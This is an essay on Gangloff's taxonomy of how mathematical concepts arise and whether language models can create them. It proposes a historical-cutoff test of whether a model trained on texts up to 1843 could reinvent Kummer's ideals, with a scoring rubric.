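In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models can find patterns in data and are rapidly learning to prove things, but can't make the leap to new explanations, as Einstein did with very little data. Gangloff, who carried out the Mathlib study of important theorems, replied in August that mathematics has no single leap of this kind. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, distinguishes four ways in which new concepts arise:

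| Source of the concept | Historical example | What he thinks current systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians study one of their own practices | Turing's analysis of a person calculating | Evaluate a proposed formalization, but not choose which practice to formalize |
| They borrow an idea from science | Entropy, first used for heat and gases, then to tell abstract systems apart | Perhaps this, if future models can experiment on simulated physical worlds |
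| A problem forces them to | Galois's groups | Find an example or counterexample, but not a new kind of object |
| They connect distant subjects | A program found a correlation between two descriptions of knots, and people proved a theorem that explained it | Notice the correlation, but not build the missing link |

He adds that people also choose conjectures in two ways. Some generalise a pattern, and others are worth proving because something else would follow from them. For example, Gerhard Frey built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's claim and suggested that no such curve could exist, which would imply that Fermat's claim was true.

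Gangloff thinks that current systems search among candidates of a type somebody has already specified, such as sets with a certain property. More computing power would make that search more thorough but wouldn't add new types. He therefore expects that strength in one row of the table won't carry over to the others, and recommends that benchmarks report a separate score for each row instead of a single score for mathematical ability.

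The recommendation is sensible even if the theory behind it is wrong, because separate scores would show whether the abilities are really distinct. Gangloff acknowledges that the theory is based on a pattern in what AI systems had achieved by August. He says he would lose his bet if a system proposed a new kind of object that later proved valuable. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof doesn't settle the bet, since each lift is a standard construction.

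The paper contains no test problems, and sorting concepts into rows could be difficult. Kummer's ideal factors came from a problem about factorisation, but Chemla argues that he took the idea from geometry, which would put them in the last row. Gangloff suggests that a new concept is usually short and leads to results that nobody could prove before, while a counterexample is long and specific. As he says, one can only apply this criterion afterwards.

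### A test on ideals

To test whether a model could take Kummer's step, researchers would need to train it only on texts written by the end of 1843, just before he noticed that unique factorisation fails. The texts would have to include German, French and Latin, the languages of much of the relevant mathematics. Because so little text survives from that period and earlier, the researchers could add calculations and elementary proofs generated by a simple program. These would improve the model's mathematics without introducing later ideas, as long as no modern language model helped to write them.

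Two checks should come before the test. The model must be able to do the mathematics of 1843, such as using quadratic reciprocity, or its failure would be uninformative. It should also assign a much lower probability to Dedekind's definition than to definitions published before the cutoff. If it doesn't, the definition has probably leaked into its training texts.

The model would then receive the rules for adding and multiplying numbers of the form a + b√−5, a calculator, and these facts:

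- 6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)
- 9 = 3 × 3 = (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5)
- 21 = 3 × 7 = (1 + 2√−5)(1 − 2√−5) = (4 + √−5)(4 − √−5)

None of these factors splits any further. The researchers would ask the machine to explain the pattern and define anything that helps, without mentioning missing factors or sets. Even choosing this problem gives the machine a hint, because the researchers know that it proved fruitful. They should mix it with dozens of other questions from the 1840s, most of which did not.

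The model would have to produce a definition exact enough for someone to program. Kummer's divisibility tests, Dedekind's sets and Kronecker's divisors would all be acceptable, as would something nobody has thought of. People should write the program, because a modern language model might supply an idea that the definition lacks. The score could work like this:

| Points | What the model supplies |
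|---|---|
| 0 | More examples, or an explanation that covers only the number 6 |
| 1 | A test for one missing factor, such as whether a + b is even |
| 2 | A rule for all the missing factors in a + b√−5, which a program confirms on thousands of numbers |
| 3 | A definition that also works in other systems, such as a + b√−14 |
| 4 | An explanation of why a + b√−3 is different |

The last row is hard because 4 equals both 2 × 2 and (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3), and ideals don't restore unique factorization until one enlarges the system to include (1 + √−3)/2.

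A second part of the score would measure whether the definition is useful. A fresh copy of the model would answer questions stated in the old vocabulary, once with the definition and once without. One such question is why 21 has exactly three factorisations. In terms of ideals, 3 is a product Q × Q′ and 7 is a product R × R′. None of these four ideals consists of the multiples of one number, but the product of any two of them does. The four ideals can be split into two pairs in three ways, each of which gives one factorisation.

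The same reasoning shows that, among the numbers a + b√−5, all factorisations of a given number into unsplittable factors have the same number of factors. This fails among the numbers a + b√−14, where 81 equals both 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 and (5 + 2√−14)(5 − 2√−14), and none of these factors splits. A solver who had only seen examples from the first system might expect the pattern to hold in the second, but a solver with the right concept could predict the failure, because some ideals in the second system consist of the multiples of one number only when raised to the fourth power.

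The researchers could count the test as a success if the model scored at least 3 points and its definition improved the second copy's answers by a margin they had fixed in advance. They would also have to report every run, because if the model wrote a thousand definitions and a person who knew about ideals picked out the right one, the person would have done part of the inventing. AM's rediscoveries raised the same problem.

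A model built today with an 1843 cutoff would probably fail. TimeCapsuleLLM had 32 more years of text and scored little better than guessing on school science. A similar test for schemes would have far more text, but it would need mathematics from the 1950s. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because the public domain in the United States reached no further.
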